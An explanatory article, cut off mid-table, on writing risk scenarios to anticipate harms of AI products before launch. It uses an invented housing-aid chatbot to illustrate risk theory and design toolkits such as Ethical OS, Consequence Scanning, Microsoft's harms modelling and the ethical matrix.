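# Risk scenarios for anticipating AI harms before a product ships

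## What is a risk scenario, and what is a team meant to do with it?

A risk scenario is a short, concrete account of how a given use of a system harms particular people. Product teams write scenarios while an AI system is still a plan or a prototype. They usually do this in a scenario exercise, a structured session where they also discuss the scenarios and act on them. The practice borrows from military and corporate planning and from software design, and it is less formal than the risk assessments that engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. Teams use it to find possible harms and to decide which ones they will take responsibility for preventing.

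### The housing-aid chatbot

As an invented example, a city plans a chatbot that tells residents whether they qualify for housing aid, a monthly payment towards the rent. A resident types in their household's size, income and rent. The chatbot compares these with the city's rules and replies that the resident does or does not appear to qualify, with a link to the application form. Caseworkers at a counter do this job now, and the city expects to close the counter once the chatbot is running. The following three risk scenarios for the chatbot are also invented.

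- Disruption: The city closes the counter two months after launch and moves its six caseworkers to checking forms in a back office. The small repairs they used to make across the desk, such as asking after a missing payslip or a child left off the form, stop happening.
- Disenfranchisement: A 74-year-old tenant with poor eyesight cannot get through the chat, and the office no longer takes questions any other way. He never receives an answer, so he has nothing to object to and nobody to object to.
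- Damage: A hotel cleaner whose hours vary types in her pay from a busy month, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that she earns too much. She never applies, falls behind on the rent, and her landlord evicts her and her two children.

Only the cleaner's story contains a wrong answer. In the other two the software could reply correctly to every question anyone puts to it.

Harm here means a loss or setback that a person, group or community suffers. This definition leaves out wrongs that cause no loss. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas, Lacey and Howard, 2025) distinguishes harms from wrongs with the example of a reckless driver who hits nobody. The driving may be wrong although no one is worse off. A chatbot that correctly turns a resident away but gives no reason might be a similar case, and a team that lists only losses will miss it.

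The people in a scenario are stakeholders. Direct stakeholders, such as the cleaner, use the system or are assessed by it. Indirect stakeholders, such as her children, have no contact with the system but are still affected by it.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Suppose the chatbot calculates annual income by multiplying one month's pay by twelve. This does no harm to a clerk on a fixed salary, but the chatbot wrongly refuses a cleaner who reports a busy month's pay. The glossary in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a hazard similarly, as a system state that can lead to loss when combined with particular conditions in the environment. Other sources use the term more loosely. The OECD definition of "AI hazard", reproduced in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers any event or circumstance that could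 plausibly lead to an incident. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that writers on AI often treat hazard, risk and threat as interchangeable.

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the EU's AI Act uses almost the same wording. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of published guides to AI ethics, found that discussions of harm tend to concern people outside the design team, while discussions of risk often concern the organisation's money and reputation. In a risk scenario, the risk is to people like the cleaner, though the city's money and reputation may also be at risk.

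### Forecasts, tests, attacks and incident reports

Unlike a forecaster, the writer of a scenario does not claim that the events in it will happen. *The Use of Scenarios* (Kahn, 1967) describes scenarios as attempts to set out a hypothetical sequence of events in some detail. Kahn answered critics who thought scenarios were divorced from reality by saying that analysts do not use them to predict. If no cleaner ever loses her flat over the chatbot, the damage scenario has not failed, because the city may have changed the chatbot in response to it. A scenario can still be bad. Kahn wanted scenarios to start from a reasonable version of the present and show people behaving plausibly, but he warned planners not to consider only the most probable course of events.

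A test case pairs an input with an expected answer, and the software passes if it gives that answer. For example, a household of three on $2,100 a month should qualify. The damage scenario could yield a dozen such cases about irregular pay, but it also covers what happens after the chatbot replies, including the unpaid rent and the landlord, which a software test does not cover.

In a red-team attack, people play the adversary and try to make a working system misbehave, for instance by getting the chatbot to reveal another applicant's income. The attack produces evidence about that system. None of the housing scenarios requires a working chatbot or an adversary; the cleaner, for example, enters her pay honestly.

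An incident report concerns something that has already happened, even if it only came close to causing harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes a definition under which the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment". The distinction is less clear in practice, since another collection, the AIAAIC Repository, also includes events that only have the potential to cause harm.

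### Scenario, likelihood and damage

The definition of risk that fits scenarios best comes from nuclear engineering. To ask about a risk, wrote Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. They gave each answer a symbol: sᵢ for a scenario, pᵢ for its probability and xᵢ for the damage it does. The risk is the whole list of these triplets:

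R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand for risk, "probability times consequence". In an invented example, a wrong refusal ending in eviction costs a household $20,000 and follows one conversation in 10,000, while a wasted trip to city hall costs $20 and follows one in ten. Each works out to $2 per conversation, so the two look equally serious, and the combined average of $4 doesn't show how much they differ. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep each pair of probability and damage separate and plot a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. If no conversation leads to both outcomes, the curve here stands at 0.1001 for losses of $20 or more and falls to 0.0001 for losses of $20,000 or more.

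In Kaplan and Garrick's scheme, the cleaner's story supplies s, which is who does what, in which order, and where things go wrong. It also supplies part of x, because a reader learns that a family loses its home and that the loss falls on two children who never used the chatbot. Kaplan and Garrick allowed x to have several components, such as deaths and lost property, and a story is good at showing what those components are. But the cleaner's story doesn't measure them or show how much the loss varies from one household to another, and it contains nothing about p.

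The name "risk scenario" is slightly inaccurate by Kaplan and Garrick's definitions. In a footnote, they define a hazard as a list of scenarios and their consequences, H = {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, without the probabilities that a risk includes. A set of risk scenarios is closer to a hazard than to a risk.

Before launch, the city has no conversations to count, so the team could only estimate p from judgment. Kaplan and Garrick think a shortage of data calls for probabilities, because they use "probability" for a degree of belief and reserve "frequency" for counts from repeated trials. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) recommended that an analyst who does not know a frequency state that uncertainty as a probability curve. A caseworker might say that the rate of wrong refusals probably lies between one in fifty and one in five hundred. Planners disagree about whether scenarios should include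 numbers, and Millett (2014) reviews the debate in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*. *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services* (2020) describes one compromise. People from technology, legal affairs and sales consult published guidelines and past incidents, discuss scenarios together, and then rank them by impact and likelihood, because no team can deal with all of them. Formal methods such as FMEA, which scores every way a function can fail, require an estimate of likelihood as part of the procedure.

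No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American assessment of nuclear accidents, worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a residual category for everything missing from the list, to which the analyst must also give a probability. They also observed that the analysis of every alternative has the same gap, so a city that scraps the chatbot and keeps the counter still has an incomplete list.

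Kaplan advised starting with a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned, which he labelled S₀. This is useful even to a team that never writes down a probability. In the chatbot's S₀, a resident asks a question, gets a correct answer, applies and receives the money. The cleaner's story departs from S₀ at the chatbot's reply. The caseworkers' story never departs from the city's plan, because the city planned to close the counter. An analyst who searched only for departures would miss the caseworkers. To notice them, someone has to question the plan itself.

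### Questioning the problem as well as the options

Donald Schön, who studied how architects, doctors and other professionals work, called this kind of questioning reflection. In *The Reflective Practitioner*, Schön (1983) objected to treating professional work as problem solving, where the ends are fixed and the expert picks the best means. He argued that somebody first has to set the problem by deciding what to pay attention to, what to leave out and what would count as an improvement. In his example, planners decide to build a road and then work out how best to build it, which is a technical question. When the road destroys a neighbourhood, they again face a situation that their techniques do not cover.

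The city's team has to solve problems such as which language model to use, how many wrong answers to tolerate, and which languages the chatbot should handle. In doing so, the team assumes that the problem with housing aid is slow answers. A reflective team also questions that assumption. Perhaps most eligible residents who miss out do so because the form requires eleven documents, in which case a faster answer about eligibility wouldn't help them.

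This leads the team to set a boundary around the project's problem space, which is the set of uses, people and possible harms that the project accepts as its own to deal with. The team could leave the eviction outside, reasoning that the landlord evicts, a court approves, and the chatbot only gave information. Or it could accept a share of responsibility for the eviction and change the design so that the chatbot passes every doubtful case to a caseworker instead of giving a flat "no". Douglas and colleagues' account favours the wider boundary, since it makes people who decide about a system responsible for the risks they impose on those who depend on their decisions. The team cannot settle the boundary in advance by calculation because, as Luusua and Ylipulli (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Risk in Design*, nobody can work out a risk before deciding what is valuable. For example,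 the team has to decide whether the caseworkers' lost routines count as damage.

In a later interview about software, Schön and Bennett (1996), *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, Schön distinguished reflection during the work, which a surprise sets off, from a deliberate pause to look back over a project, and from criticism of one's own habits, such as "falling in love with an initial design idea". A scenario exercise is mostly the deliberate pause, but it also depends on surprise. Schön described MIT students who drew bridges in a program called Growltiger, put loads on them, and watched them bend in ways the students could not explain. Working out why taught them more than a tutoring program had. A written scenario has no simulation to reveal the writer's mistakes, so any surprise in it has to come from someone who knows something the rest of the team does not, such as a caseworker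 who has often watched tenants mistake a good month for a typical one.

Technical authors working alone seem to produce few surprises of this kind. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS began asking for a statement of possible harms with each paper. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read 35 of the accepted papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). Some authors took "benefits" to mean benefits to companies or governments, thought of harm only in connection with war or mass disaster, or assumed that any bad intentions would be the users'. The study doesn't count how often each theme appeared, and its subjects were researchers rather than product teams, so it illustrates the habit but doesn't show how common it is. One remedy it proposes is reflexivity, which means questioning one's own assumptions, including the assumption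 that adopting a technology does good.

### From war planning to software design

Herman Kahn began using scenarios for planning in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Until then, a scenario had been the outline of a play or film. Millett recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes. Kahn thought one of the chief merits of scenarios was that they force analysts to deal with details they could avoid by staying with abstractions. He also admitted that scenarios may be little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

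Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, knew Kahn's approach and tried it on the oil business. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how his group presented Shell's top managers with four futures in the early 1970s. Each was internally consistent, and they differed in economic growth, oil taxes and demand for other fuels, but the managers could do nothing with them. Wack concluded that scenarios which merely put numbers on obvious uncertainties are useless for decisions, and that good ones change managers' assumptions about how the world works. By his standard, a scenario in which the chatbot is right 85 per cent of the time instead of 95 is a poor one, and the story of an accurate chatbot that empties the counter is better. Wack credits the method with preparing Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. But he had run the planning himself, and there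 was no equivalent company without scenarios to compare Shell with.

Software designers wrote scenarios about a person using a computer rather than about nations and markets. In *Five reasons for scenario-based design*, Carroll argues that stories of people using a system prompt developers to reflect while they work, and that they are "at once concrete and flexible", which suits a design that is still changing. Risk scenarios also describe people using a system, but they share Kahn's interest in what goes wrong. Toolkits such as Ethical OS and the value scenarios method combine the same two elements.

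### Why teams do this early

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described a dilemma that Boyarskaya and colleagues quote: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change is slow and expensive. During planning, the city can keep its counter open two mornings a week by adding a line to the budget. A year after launch, it has given up the office lease, moved the caseworkers, and signed a support contract written for a service without them.

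Some faults also cannot be repaired later. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) points to a growing recognition that certain ethical concerns are part of how a team has formulated its problem, so that only a redesign removes them. Improving the chatbot's answers, for example, would not give the 74-year-old tenant a person to talk to. The paper also reports that product teams in industry were most interested in ways to avoid such problems from the start.

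The team still faces the other half of Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, it knows little about who will use the chatbot, so its scenarios will get details wrong. Kahn thought such mistakes were secondary for some purposes, which seems right as long as the response takes little time or money. If the tenant turns out to have a daughter who fills in the chat for him, the city has lost two mornings of a caseworker's week. Before abandoning the chatbot because of his story, the city would need to know how many tenants are like him.

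## How do the established toolkits run a scenario exercise?

The published toolkits give a team material to start a scenario exercise with. Value scenarios come with a list of elements that a story should contain, Ethical OS with fourteen finished stories, and Judgment Call with a deck of cards. Consequence Scanning supplies a few questions, and Microsoft's harms modelling supplies a long list of harms. The starting material strongly influences which harms a team talks about.

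### Value scenarios

Value scenarios are a method from value sensitive design, an approach that accounts for human values throughout the design of a technology. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) dates the approach to the mid-1990s and uses value scenarios as its worked example.

Nathan and colleagues introduced value scenarios in 2007 as an extension of the stories software designers already wrote about people using a system. Those stories tend to follow one user through one task. A value scenario covers direct and indirect stakeholders, the passage of time, pervasiveness (what happens once the technology is everywhere), the values at stake, and systemic effects (changes in how other people and institutions behave).

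An invented value scenario for the housing-aid chatbot might go like this. Four years after launch, most cities in the region have the same chatbot. Letting agents have noticed that its reply is a free check on whether a tenant can pay, so they ask every applicant for a screenshot. The hotel cleaner who was wrongly told "no" in a busy month now loses the aid and the flat she was applying for. A man who never wanted aid has to type his family's income into a city website before an agent will show him a room. The story includes letting agents, who appear nowhere in the city's plans, because the writer had to describe what happens when everyone has the chatbot.

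By the end, the team has a page or two of prose. It can also have a list of the people involved if it analyses direct and indirect stakeholders beforehand. *Methods*, a chapter for technology-policy students at the University of Washington, introduces this stakeholder analysis alongside value scenarios.

The exercise is weakest when the story depends on a long chain of events. In the screenshot story, several cities have to buy the chatbot, agents have to spot the opportunity, and no regulator can object. The team can't use the five elements to judge whether all of that is likely. The elements also don't include a step for turning the story into a change to the product. The team could still get a simple idea from it, such as leaving the resident's name and the date off the reply so that a screenshot proves nothing.

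### Ethical OS

Ethical OS, short for Ethical Operating System, is a free slide deck from August 2018. Its makers are the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting organisation in California, and Omidyar Network, an investment firm that the founder of eBay set up with his wife. The deck runs to 78 pages, according to a guide for programmers and teachers, *Ethical OS Toolkit* (2018). The team gets fourteen scenarios of technology going wrong, a checklist of questions, and seven strategies for acting on what it finds. The questions cover eight "risk zones":

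- truth, disinformation and propaganda
- addiction and the dopamine economy
- economic and asset inequalities
- machine ethics and algorithmic biases
- the surveillance state
- data control and monetization
- implicit trust and user understanding
- hateful and criminal actors

In a case study also called *Ethical OS Toolkit*, the toolkit's promoters say that most founders and engineers concentrate on the problem they set out to solve and overlook the new ones they might create, so the scenarios are meant to exercise a "shadow imagination". The team should then consider all 21 questions on the checklist, including those that look irrelevant. The promoters chose a ten-year horizon because they think a technology typically takes that long to disrupt social norms.

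Institute for the Future's *Designing an Ethical Operating System* describes a two-and-a-half-hour class that the institute ran in April 2019 for 27 Stanford students and alumni. Jane McGonigal, a game designer at the institute, went through the eight zones with real examples. The participants ran a technology, ideally one they were designing, through the checklist and voted on the most urgent zone. Disinformation and data control got the most votes. The teachers then presented four of the fourteen scenarios, and each small group invented a product to fit one of them and made an advertisement for it.

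The participants therefore finished with a completed checklist, the result of a vote, and an advertisement for something nobody was building. That criticism applies more to the evening than to the toolkit, because a product team could spend the last hour on the seven strategies instead. Some of the strategies are hard to apply in a design meeting, though. In one, companies pay outsiders "bounties" for finding social risks, as they already pay hackers for finding security flaws. The city's team is unlikely to get such a programme approved before launch.

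The checklist would help the city with some harms more than others. The law firm Foley Hoag published a sample of the questions, and one of them, "Do you really need to collect it?", is useful for data on a household's pay. The question on jobs is less useful here because it concerns the effect of reduced employment on the economy and social stability. The city is keeping its six caseworkers but losing the work they did in person, so a team could truthfully answer that employment is unchanged and never consider that loss.

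Later events partly matched two of the 2019 advertisements. One group advertised a chatbot that imitated the user's favourite celebrity. In September 2023 Meta released chatbots with the faces of Snoop Dogg, Kendall Jenner and other celebrities, and it dropped them within a year. Another group advertised a service that would send a person's loved ones a recording of that person pleading with them to vote. No such service has caught on, but in January 2024 thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in an imitation of President Biden's voice, urging them to skip the state's primary. The students had foreseen an emotional use of a familiar voice, but to encourage voting rather than discourage it. These cases illustrate what the scenarios led people to imagine, but they don't measure accuracy, because the groups were writing advertisements rather than forecasts, and anyone who picks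 examples afterwards can pick ones that fit.

In 2021 the Institute for the Future adapted the toolkit for governments. The draft included a Futures Wheel, a diagram on which people brainstorm the consequences of a decision, then the consequences of those consequences, and so on. When the designers tried it with experts and peers, the institute reports, the written version needed a facilitator or a long explanation to be useful, a problem that any team working alone may meet. They replaced it with a tree that splits a policy choice into one good outcome and one bad one. If the city put "close the counter" at the root, the good outcome might be shorter waits, and the bad one might be that the 74-year-old tenant never gets an answer. The team then asks what could fix the bad outcome and what it might have done to avoid it.

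The institute admits that using only two branches leaves out a lot of detail and that people disagree about which outcomes are good. For example, a finance officer and the caseworkers might put moving the caseworkers to a back office on opposite branches.

### Judgment Call

*Judgment Call the Game* (Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy, 2019) combines value sensitive design with design fiction, which uses made-up objects from an imagined world to start a discussion. In this game the object is a product review. An online guide of the same name gives the opening steps. The team picks a real or fictional product and lists the people who use it, the people it affects indirectly, and the people it excludes. Each player draws a stakeholder card, a rating card, and a card with one of Microsoft's ethical principles, such as fairness, then writes a review of the product as that stakeholder.

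A player who draws the elderly tenant, two stars and inclusiveness might write: "My neighbour says it is very quick. I could not make the words any bigger, and when I rang the office a recording told me to use the chatbot." The rating card keeps players from writing only complaints. A player who draws five stars for a letting agent has to work out why the agent would love the chatbot, and may think of the screenshots without looking for misuse.

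The team ends up with a set of reviews and, if someone took notes, a record of the discussion. In a premortem, a team supposes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons. The result is similar, but from the team's own point of view.

One weakness is that the players invent the reviews. A software engineer who writes as a 74-year-old tenant is giving an engineer's idea of old age, and everyone else at the table may share it. The principle cards may also narrow the discussion. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) worry that lists of ethical principles make any concern outside the list seem illegitimate. They cite a satire by Keyes and colleagues in which a system that turns the elderly into "high-nutrient slurry" still meets the principles of fairness, accountability and transparency.

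Widder and colleagues also watched four teams, 16 people in all, play a similar game called *What Could Go Wrong?*. Three teams worked at technology or media companies, and the fourth was a group of activists. Each round pairs a technology, such as autonomous food delivery, with a card naming a user or a mishap, such as "blind user" or "locusts". The teams played three to eight rounds in an hour and a half. In interviews afterwards, some company players said the conversation was more creative than their ethics discussions at work, which tended to jump to a technical fix.

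The study nevertheless concludes that such games are unlikely to change a product directly, partly because the hypothetical cases have so little to do with the product. The researchers based this conclusion on interviews and did not measure the effect, as each team played in one session and there was no comparison group. Judgment Call may be slightly more likely to change a product when the team reviews its own, which the rules allow.

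### Consequence Scanning

Doteveryone, a British non-profit, designed Consequence Scanning as a regular meeting within agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles of a few weeks. The team gets a manual and answers three questions. What are the intended and unintended consequences of this product or feature? Which good consequences does the team want to focus on? Which consequences does it want to mitigate? People write their answers on notes and sort them by whether the team can act on the consequence, only influence it, or only monitor it.

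The team draws the boundary of its problem space by sorting the notes. The chatbot's multiplication of one month's pay by twelve goes under "act" because a programmer can change it this week. The letting agents' use of the reply goes under "influence" because the city can write to them but can't forbid them to ask. The note about elderly residents who give up on the chat might go under "monitor". The team can return to the wall of sorted notes in the next cycle, when it knows more.

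Harms can get lost in the "monitor" pile. The elderly tenant never completes a chat, so the chatbot's records show at most an abandoned session. To notice him, someone would have to compare the ages of this year's applicants with last year's. Although a note about him looks like a decision to monitor him, it is of little use until it specifies who will make that comparison and when.

The questions are also so open that a team that has never considered letting agents will probably not think of them here. The manual's exercise is meant to include user advocates and people from outside the organisation as well as the team, which partly makes up for this.

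### Microsoft's harms modelling

Microsoft's *Types of harm* supplies much more of the content. It lists 39 kinds of harm under four headings: risk of injury, denial of consequential services, infringement on human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Each kind comes with a description, one or more questions for the team, and an example. In one example, which is close to the city's case, an algorithm that manages the queue for public housing makes people with international-sounding names wait longer for vouchers.

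All three housing stories from the city's first attempt fit this list. The elderly tenant's story comes under "digital divide", where the team asks what skills and equipment people need to benefit. The caseworkers' story comes under "devaluation of individual expertise". The cleaner's comes under "insurance and benefit discrimination", if the team agrees that a rule penalising irregular pay is a biased standard. The team also has to consider "loss of effective remedy", which covers people who can't find out why a decision was made or contest it, such as the resident whom the chatbot correctly turns away without explanation.

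The list can also prompt new stories. Microsoft illustrates "amplification of power inequality" with a job website that shuts out homeless people by requiring a home address and phone number. Someone on the city's team might then notice that the chatbot asks for the monthly rent. A woman sleeping on her sister's sofa pays no rent, so she can't get past this third question, although she may need housing help more than anyone who can.

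Once the team has its list, it rates each harm by four factors. Severity is how acutely the technology could affect someone's well-being, and scale is how widely the effect could spread across a population. Probability is how likely the effect is, and frequency is how often a person or group would experience it. For the housing stories, a team might write down something like these invented ratings:

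| Scenario | Severity | Scale | Probability | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cleaner is wrongly refused and then evicted | Very high | A few households | Low | Once |
| The elderly tenant can't use the chat | High | Several hundred residents | High | Whenever he needs help |
| The caseworkers stop repairing forms at the counter | Low for most applicants | Everyone with an incomplete form | Nearly certain | Daily |

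A team that ranks harms by severity would start with the cleaner, and one that ranks them by probability would start with the caseworkers. Microsoft tells teams to use the ratings to set priorities but gives no rule for combining them, whereas a formal method such as FMEA sets the formula in advance. Having no rule leaves room for judgment, but it also lets a team emphasize whichever rating makes an inconvenient harm look minor.

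The finished harms model is a list of rated harms. Microsoft then advises the team to ask the people who might be harmed for more information, and to develop and test ways of dealing with the worst harms. The likely problem is that a team with 39 rows to complete will stop telling stories. "Digital divide", for example, becomes a scenario only when somebody adds details such as a tenant, a small screen and an office that no longer answers questions. A team could guard against this problem with an ethical matrix, a grid that pairs particular stakeholders with particular behaviours of the system.

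### Uptake and upkeep

Most figures on uptake concern Ethical OS and come from its promoters. At the launch, Omidyar Network announced that nearly 20 technology companies, schools and start-ups, including Mozilla, were piloting the toolkit. In a later case study, the promoters reported that Juggernaut, an agency that worked on the project, had trained more than 200 companies, and that more than 10,000 people had taken online training based on the toolkit. The 200 companies learned to apply the checklist to their products, so that figure is weak evidence of how many teams used the scenarios. None of these figures measures how many products changed as a result.

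There is only indirect evidence that three of the other toolkits, Consequence Scanning, Judgment Call and Microsoft's harms modelling, are used. Wong, Madaio and Merrill kept all three when they excluded toolkits that seemed to have little use from their analysis in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*. They judged use by signs such as search rankings, lists compiled by practitioners, and one author's knowledge of the industry, and they say they could not confirm how widely each toolkit had been adopted.

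Ethical OS also shows few signs of upkeep. The Institut du Numérique Responsable's directory entry, *Ethical os toolkit*, gives the page for the 2021 government playbook as the official Ethical OS website. *Ethical OS Risk Mitigation Manual* (2022), a civic-technology directory entry last edited in December 2024, links to an archived copy of the same page. The original therefore seems to survive mainly through its successor and through copies. The OECD catalogue lists the toolkit under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it non-commercially.

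Doteveryone closed in 2020. Microsoft's list of harms was still online in July 2024, but that doesn't show that anyone is maintaining a toolkit in 2026. People can use a card game or a set of questions without updates, but the examples become outdated. The Ethical OS scenarios, for instance, are four years older than ChatGPT.

### The criticism that toolkits ignore power

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, the best-known criticism of these products, Wong, Madaio and Merrill read the documentation of 27 toolkits, 16 of them from technology companies. Many of the toolkits describe ethics as a social matter as well as a technical one and urge teams to involve outsiders. But they mostly supply technical work for developers and data scientists, with little advice on how to find outsiders or what to do with them. Microsoft's instructions for harms modelling are typical. They allow one person to do the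 exercise alone, though ideally developers, designers, researchers and business managers do it together. That list includes only people who help to build the product, not outsiders such as the elderly tenant.

The toolkits also assume that noticing a harm leads to fixing it, either because an individual reflects and then influences the project or because a team talks in good faith and reaches agreement. Wong and his co-authors object that an employee may see a harm, fail to persuade anyone, and feel pressure to keep quiet. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, offered resources on workplace organising.

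The complaint about technical work applies only weakly to scenario exercises. Eleven of the 27 toolkits include open-source code, much of it for measuring bias in a model, so it makes sense that they prescribe technical work. The paper names Consequence Scanning among the few exceptions, and a team can discuss an evicted cleaner without knowing statistics. The complaint about power is more serious. The three researchers based it on documents, without watching teams at work, but interviews by Widder and colleagues support it. One company employee was willing to discuss worker exploitation among peers but not with managers in the room. Others described colleagues who dismissed a concern as an "edge case" or pressed for something more relevant to the product. The team that played with its manager reported no such filtering, but its members had experience in formal ethics work and regarded one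 another as peers.

Suppose the city's finance director has decided to close the counter. A junior analyst brings the elderly tenant's story to a Consequence Scanning session, and the product manager correctly replies that the counter is out of scope. The decision to close it stands, even though nobody disputed the story.

The best reply to the critics is that a toolkit gives people like the analyst some protection when they raise a problem. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study of fairness checklists by Madaio, who also co-wrote the critique, and others. Some workers in that study feared that raising fairness problems would harm their careers or get them "labeled a troublemaker", and the researchers found that a checklist might make it legitimate to speak up. The analyst might not dare to question the budget, but can point to "devaluation of individual expertise" on Microsoft's list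 and say the team has to consider it. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* allows for this argument, since it does not call for abolishing toolkits and accepts that borrowing the language of business risk can give ethics work access to a company's existing procedures.

This reply seems right but limited. The cover extends only to harms on the list, a worry Widder and colleagues raise about principles and checklists in general. It also protects the analyst's right to speak without giving anyone in the room the power to reopen the counter. Wong and his co-authors suggest that toolkits should help people work out who holds power in their organisation and act together, through professional networks or unions if need be. Widder and colleagues see a modest role for games here, because players find out which colleagues share their concerns.

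The city's team could start by writing next to each scenario the name of the person who can approve a change. For the counter, that is the finance director. Inviting the director might get two mornings a week restored immediately, or it might keep the analyst quiet. It may be better for the team to hold one session without the director, then a shorter one where they present the tenant's story to the director together.

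## How does a team map a product's possible harms with scenarios?

A team that doesn't want to depend on ready-made cards or lists can start from its own product. It describes the system and its use, then lists the stakeholders and the ways the system might behave. It combines the two lists in an ethical matrix, where each cell pairs a stakeholder with a behaviour. The team then writes scenarios for some of the cells, groups the harms, and decides which of them fall within the project's scope. The matrix for the housing-aid chatbot has thirty cells, and most of them contain something that the city's first three stories left out.

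### Describing the chatbot

The city's programmers might describe the chatbot to their colleagues as "an AI assistant that tells residents whether they qualify for housing aid". A caseworker who hears only this can worry about wrong answers only in general terms. If the programmers add that the chatbot multiplies one month's pay by twelve, the caseworker can point out how that would affect someone like the hotel cleaner.

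Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI LEGO*, studied this handover from technical staff to colleagues who know the users better than the software. They first held design sessions with four AI developers, two product managers and two interface designers. All eight thought someone technical should draft the plan for a new system. One complained of a product manager who "often overestimates what the model can achieve". But three found it hard to turn technical specifications into choices their colleagues could judge. All eight preferred a description divided into stages of development to a plain one.

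The researchers then built a web tool with prompts for eight stages, from formulating the problem to collecting feedback, and tested it with 18 other practitioners in six teams. In each team, a developer wrote plans for three AI products based on real incidents. A product manager and a designer, working separately, then looked for design choices that could lead to harm. They found an average of 1.9 such choices when the plan was in Google Docs and they had Microsoft's harms modelling as a guide, and 5.6 with the full version of the tool.

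A poor description probably explains part of the gap. One developer had "no clue of what to describe and where to start from" in Google Docs, and a reviewer can't object to a choice that the developer never wrote down. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because reviewers with the full tool also had a checklist for each stage and could question stakeholders simulated by a language model. Eight of the twelve reviewers gave the simulated stakeholders most of the credit. Two of the researchers judged the extra harms to be no more severe.

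The eight stages mostly concern how a team builds a system. The city also has to describe how people will use it. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, starts an audit by fixing the use: where, when and how people use the algorithm, who they are, and what decisions they make with it. Cathy O'Neil is a mathematician who runs a company that audits algorithms. An invented description of the chatbot that covers both might read:

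> Residents use the chatbot on a phone or computer at any hour. It asks for household size, one month's pay and the monthly rent, in English or in translation. It multiplies the pay by twelve, compares the result with the city's limits, and says whether the household appears to qualify. The city keeps the answers but no contact details. The counter closes two months after launch.

A purely technical plan would leave out the last sentence, because closing the counter is the city's decision and has nothing to do with the software. The caseworkers should also correct the description before anyone uses it. In the *AI LEGO* test, knowledge passed only from the developer to the others, which Wu and colleagues list as a limitation.

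### From dairy cows to algorithms

Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at the University of Nottingham, introduced the ethical matrix in 1994 to help people judge new food and farming technologies, even if they had not studied ethics. In the standard version, set out in the *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006), the rows are producers, consumers, treated organisms and wildlife. The columns are respect for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness, which Mepham adapted from medical ethics.

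The manual's main example is bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that raises a cow's milk yield by 12 to 15 per cent. Under "dairy farmers" and "wellbeing", the manual records that some American farmers had increased their profits while others seemed to be losing money on it. Under "consumers" and "autonomy", it notes that most American milk had no label, so shoppers couldn't avoid milk from treated cows. Under "dairy cows" and "wellbeing", it lists lameness, udder infections and other diseases.

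The United States licensed the hormone and the European Union banned it. Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, quote a European Commission report that says animal welfare "does not appear to have been an issue" in the American decision. They think the matrix is useful for preventing this kind of omission. It includes a row for the cows from the start, so a committee has to fill it in.

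O'Neil and Hanna Gunn adapted the matrix for algorithms in a 2020 book chapter. In *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Symons (2025) describes it as a tool to help data scientists and ethicists understand the design process. The rows are still stakeholders, but the columns are now their concerns. O'Neil's company asks representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and turns the answers into columns. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* illustrates this with software that blocks suspicious payments. Customers fear false alarms, which freeze their accounts. The payments company worries more about the frauds that get through, which honest customers hardly notice. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference, but the matrix has a separate cell for each group's view of each type of error.

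### Thirty cells

The city's team uses system behaviours as columns, because a programmer can look for a behaviour more easily than for a lack of fairness. Applicants and the housing office are direct stakeholders. Landlords, children and, once they have moved to the back office, the caseworkers are indirect stakeholders. A child who types for a parent becomes a direct stakeholder. The entries below are invented, and each is a prompt for a possible scenario.

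| | Wrongly says no | Wrongly says yes | Answers late or never | Treats groups differently | Works as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Never applies and falls behind on the rent | Signs a lease, counting on money that never comes | Misses the deadline for this month's payment | Gets more wrong answers if paid by the hour | Has nobody to ask once the counter closes |
| **Applicant with limited English** | Can't tell which answer led to the refusal | Learns of the mistake from a letter in English | Gives up when the chatbot misreads a question | Gets a translation that lacks the explanatory notes | Loses the caseworker who spoke her language |
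| **Caseworker** | Meets the family only after the eviction notice | Has to refuse people whom the chatbot encouraged | Takes angry calls with no record of the chat | Can't explain why two neighbours got different answers | Stops repairing forms across the desk |
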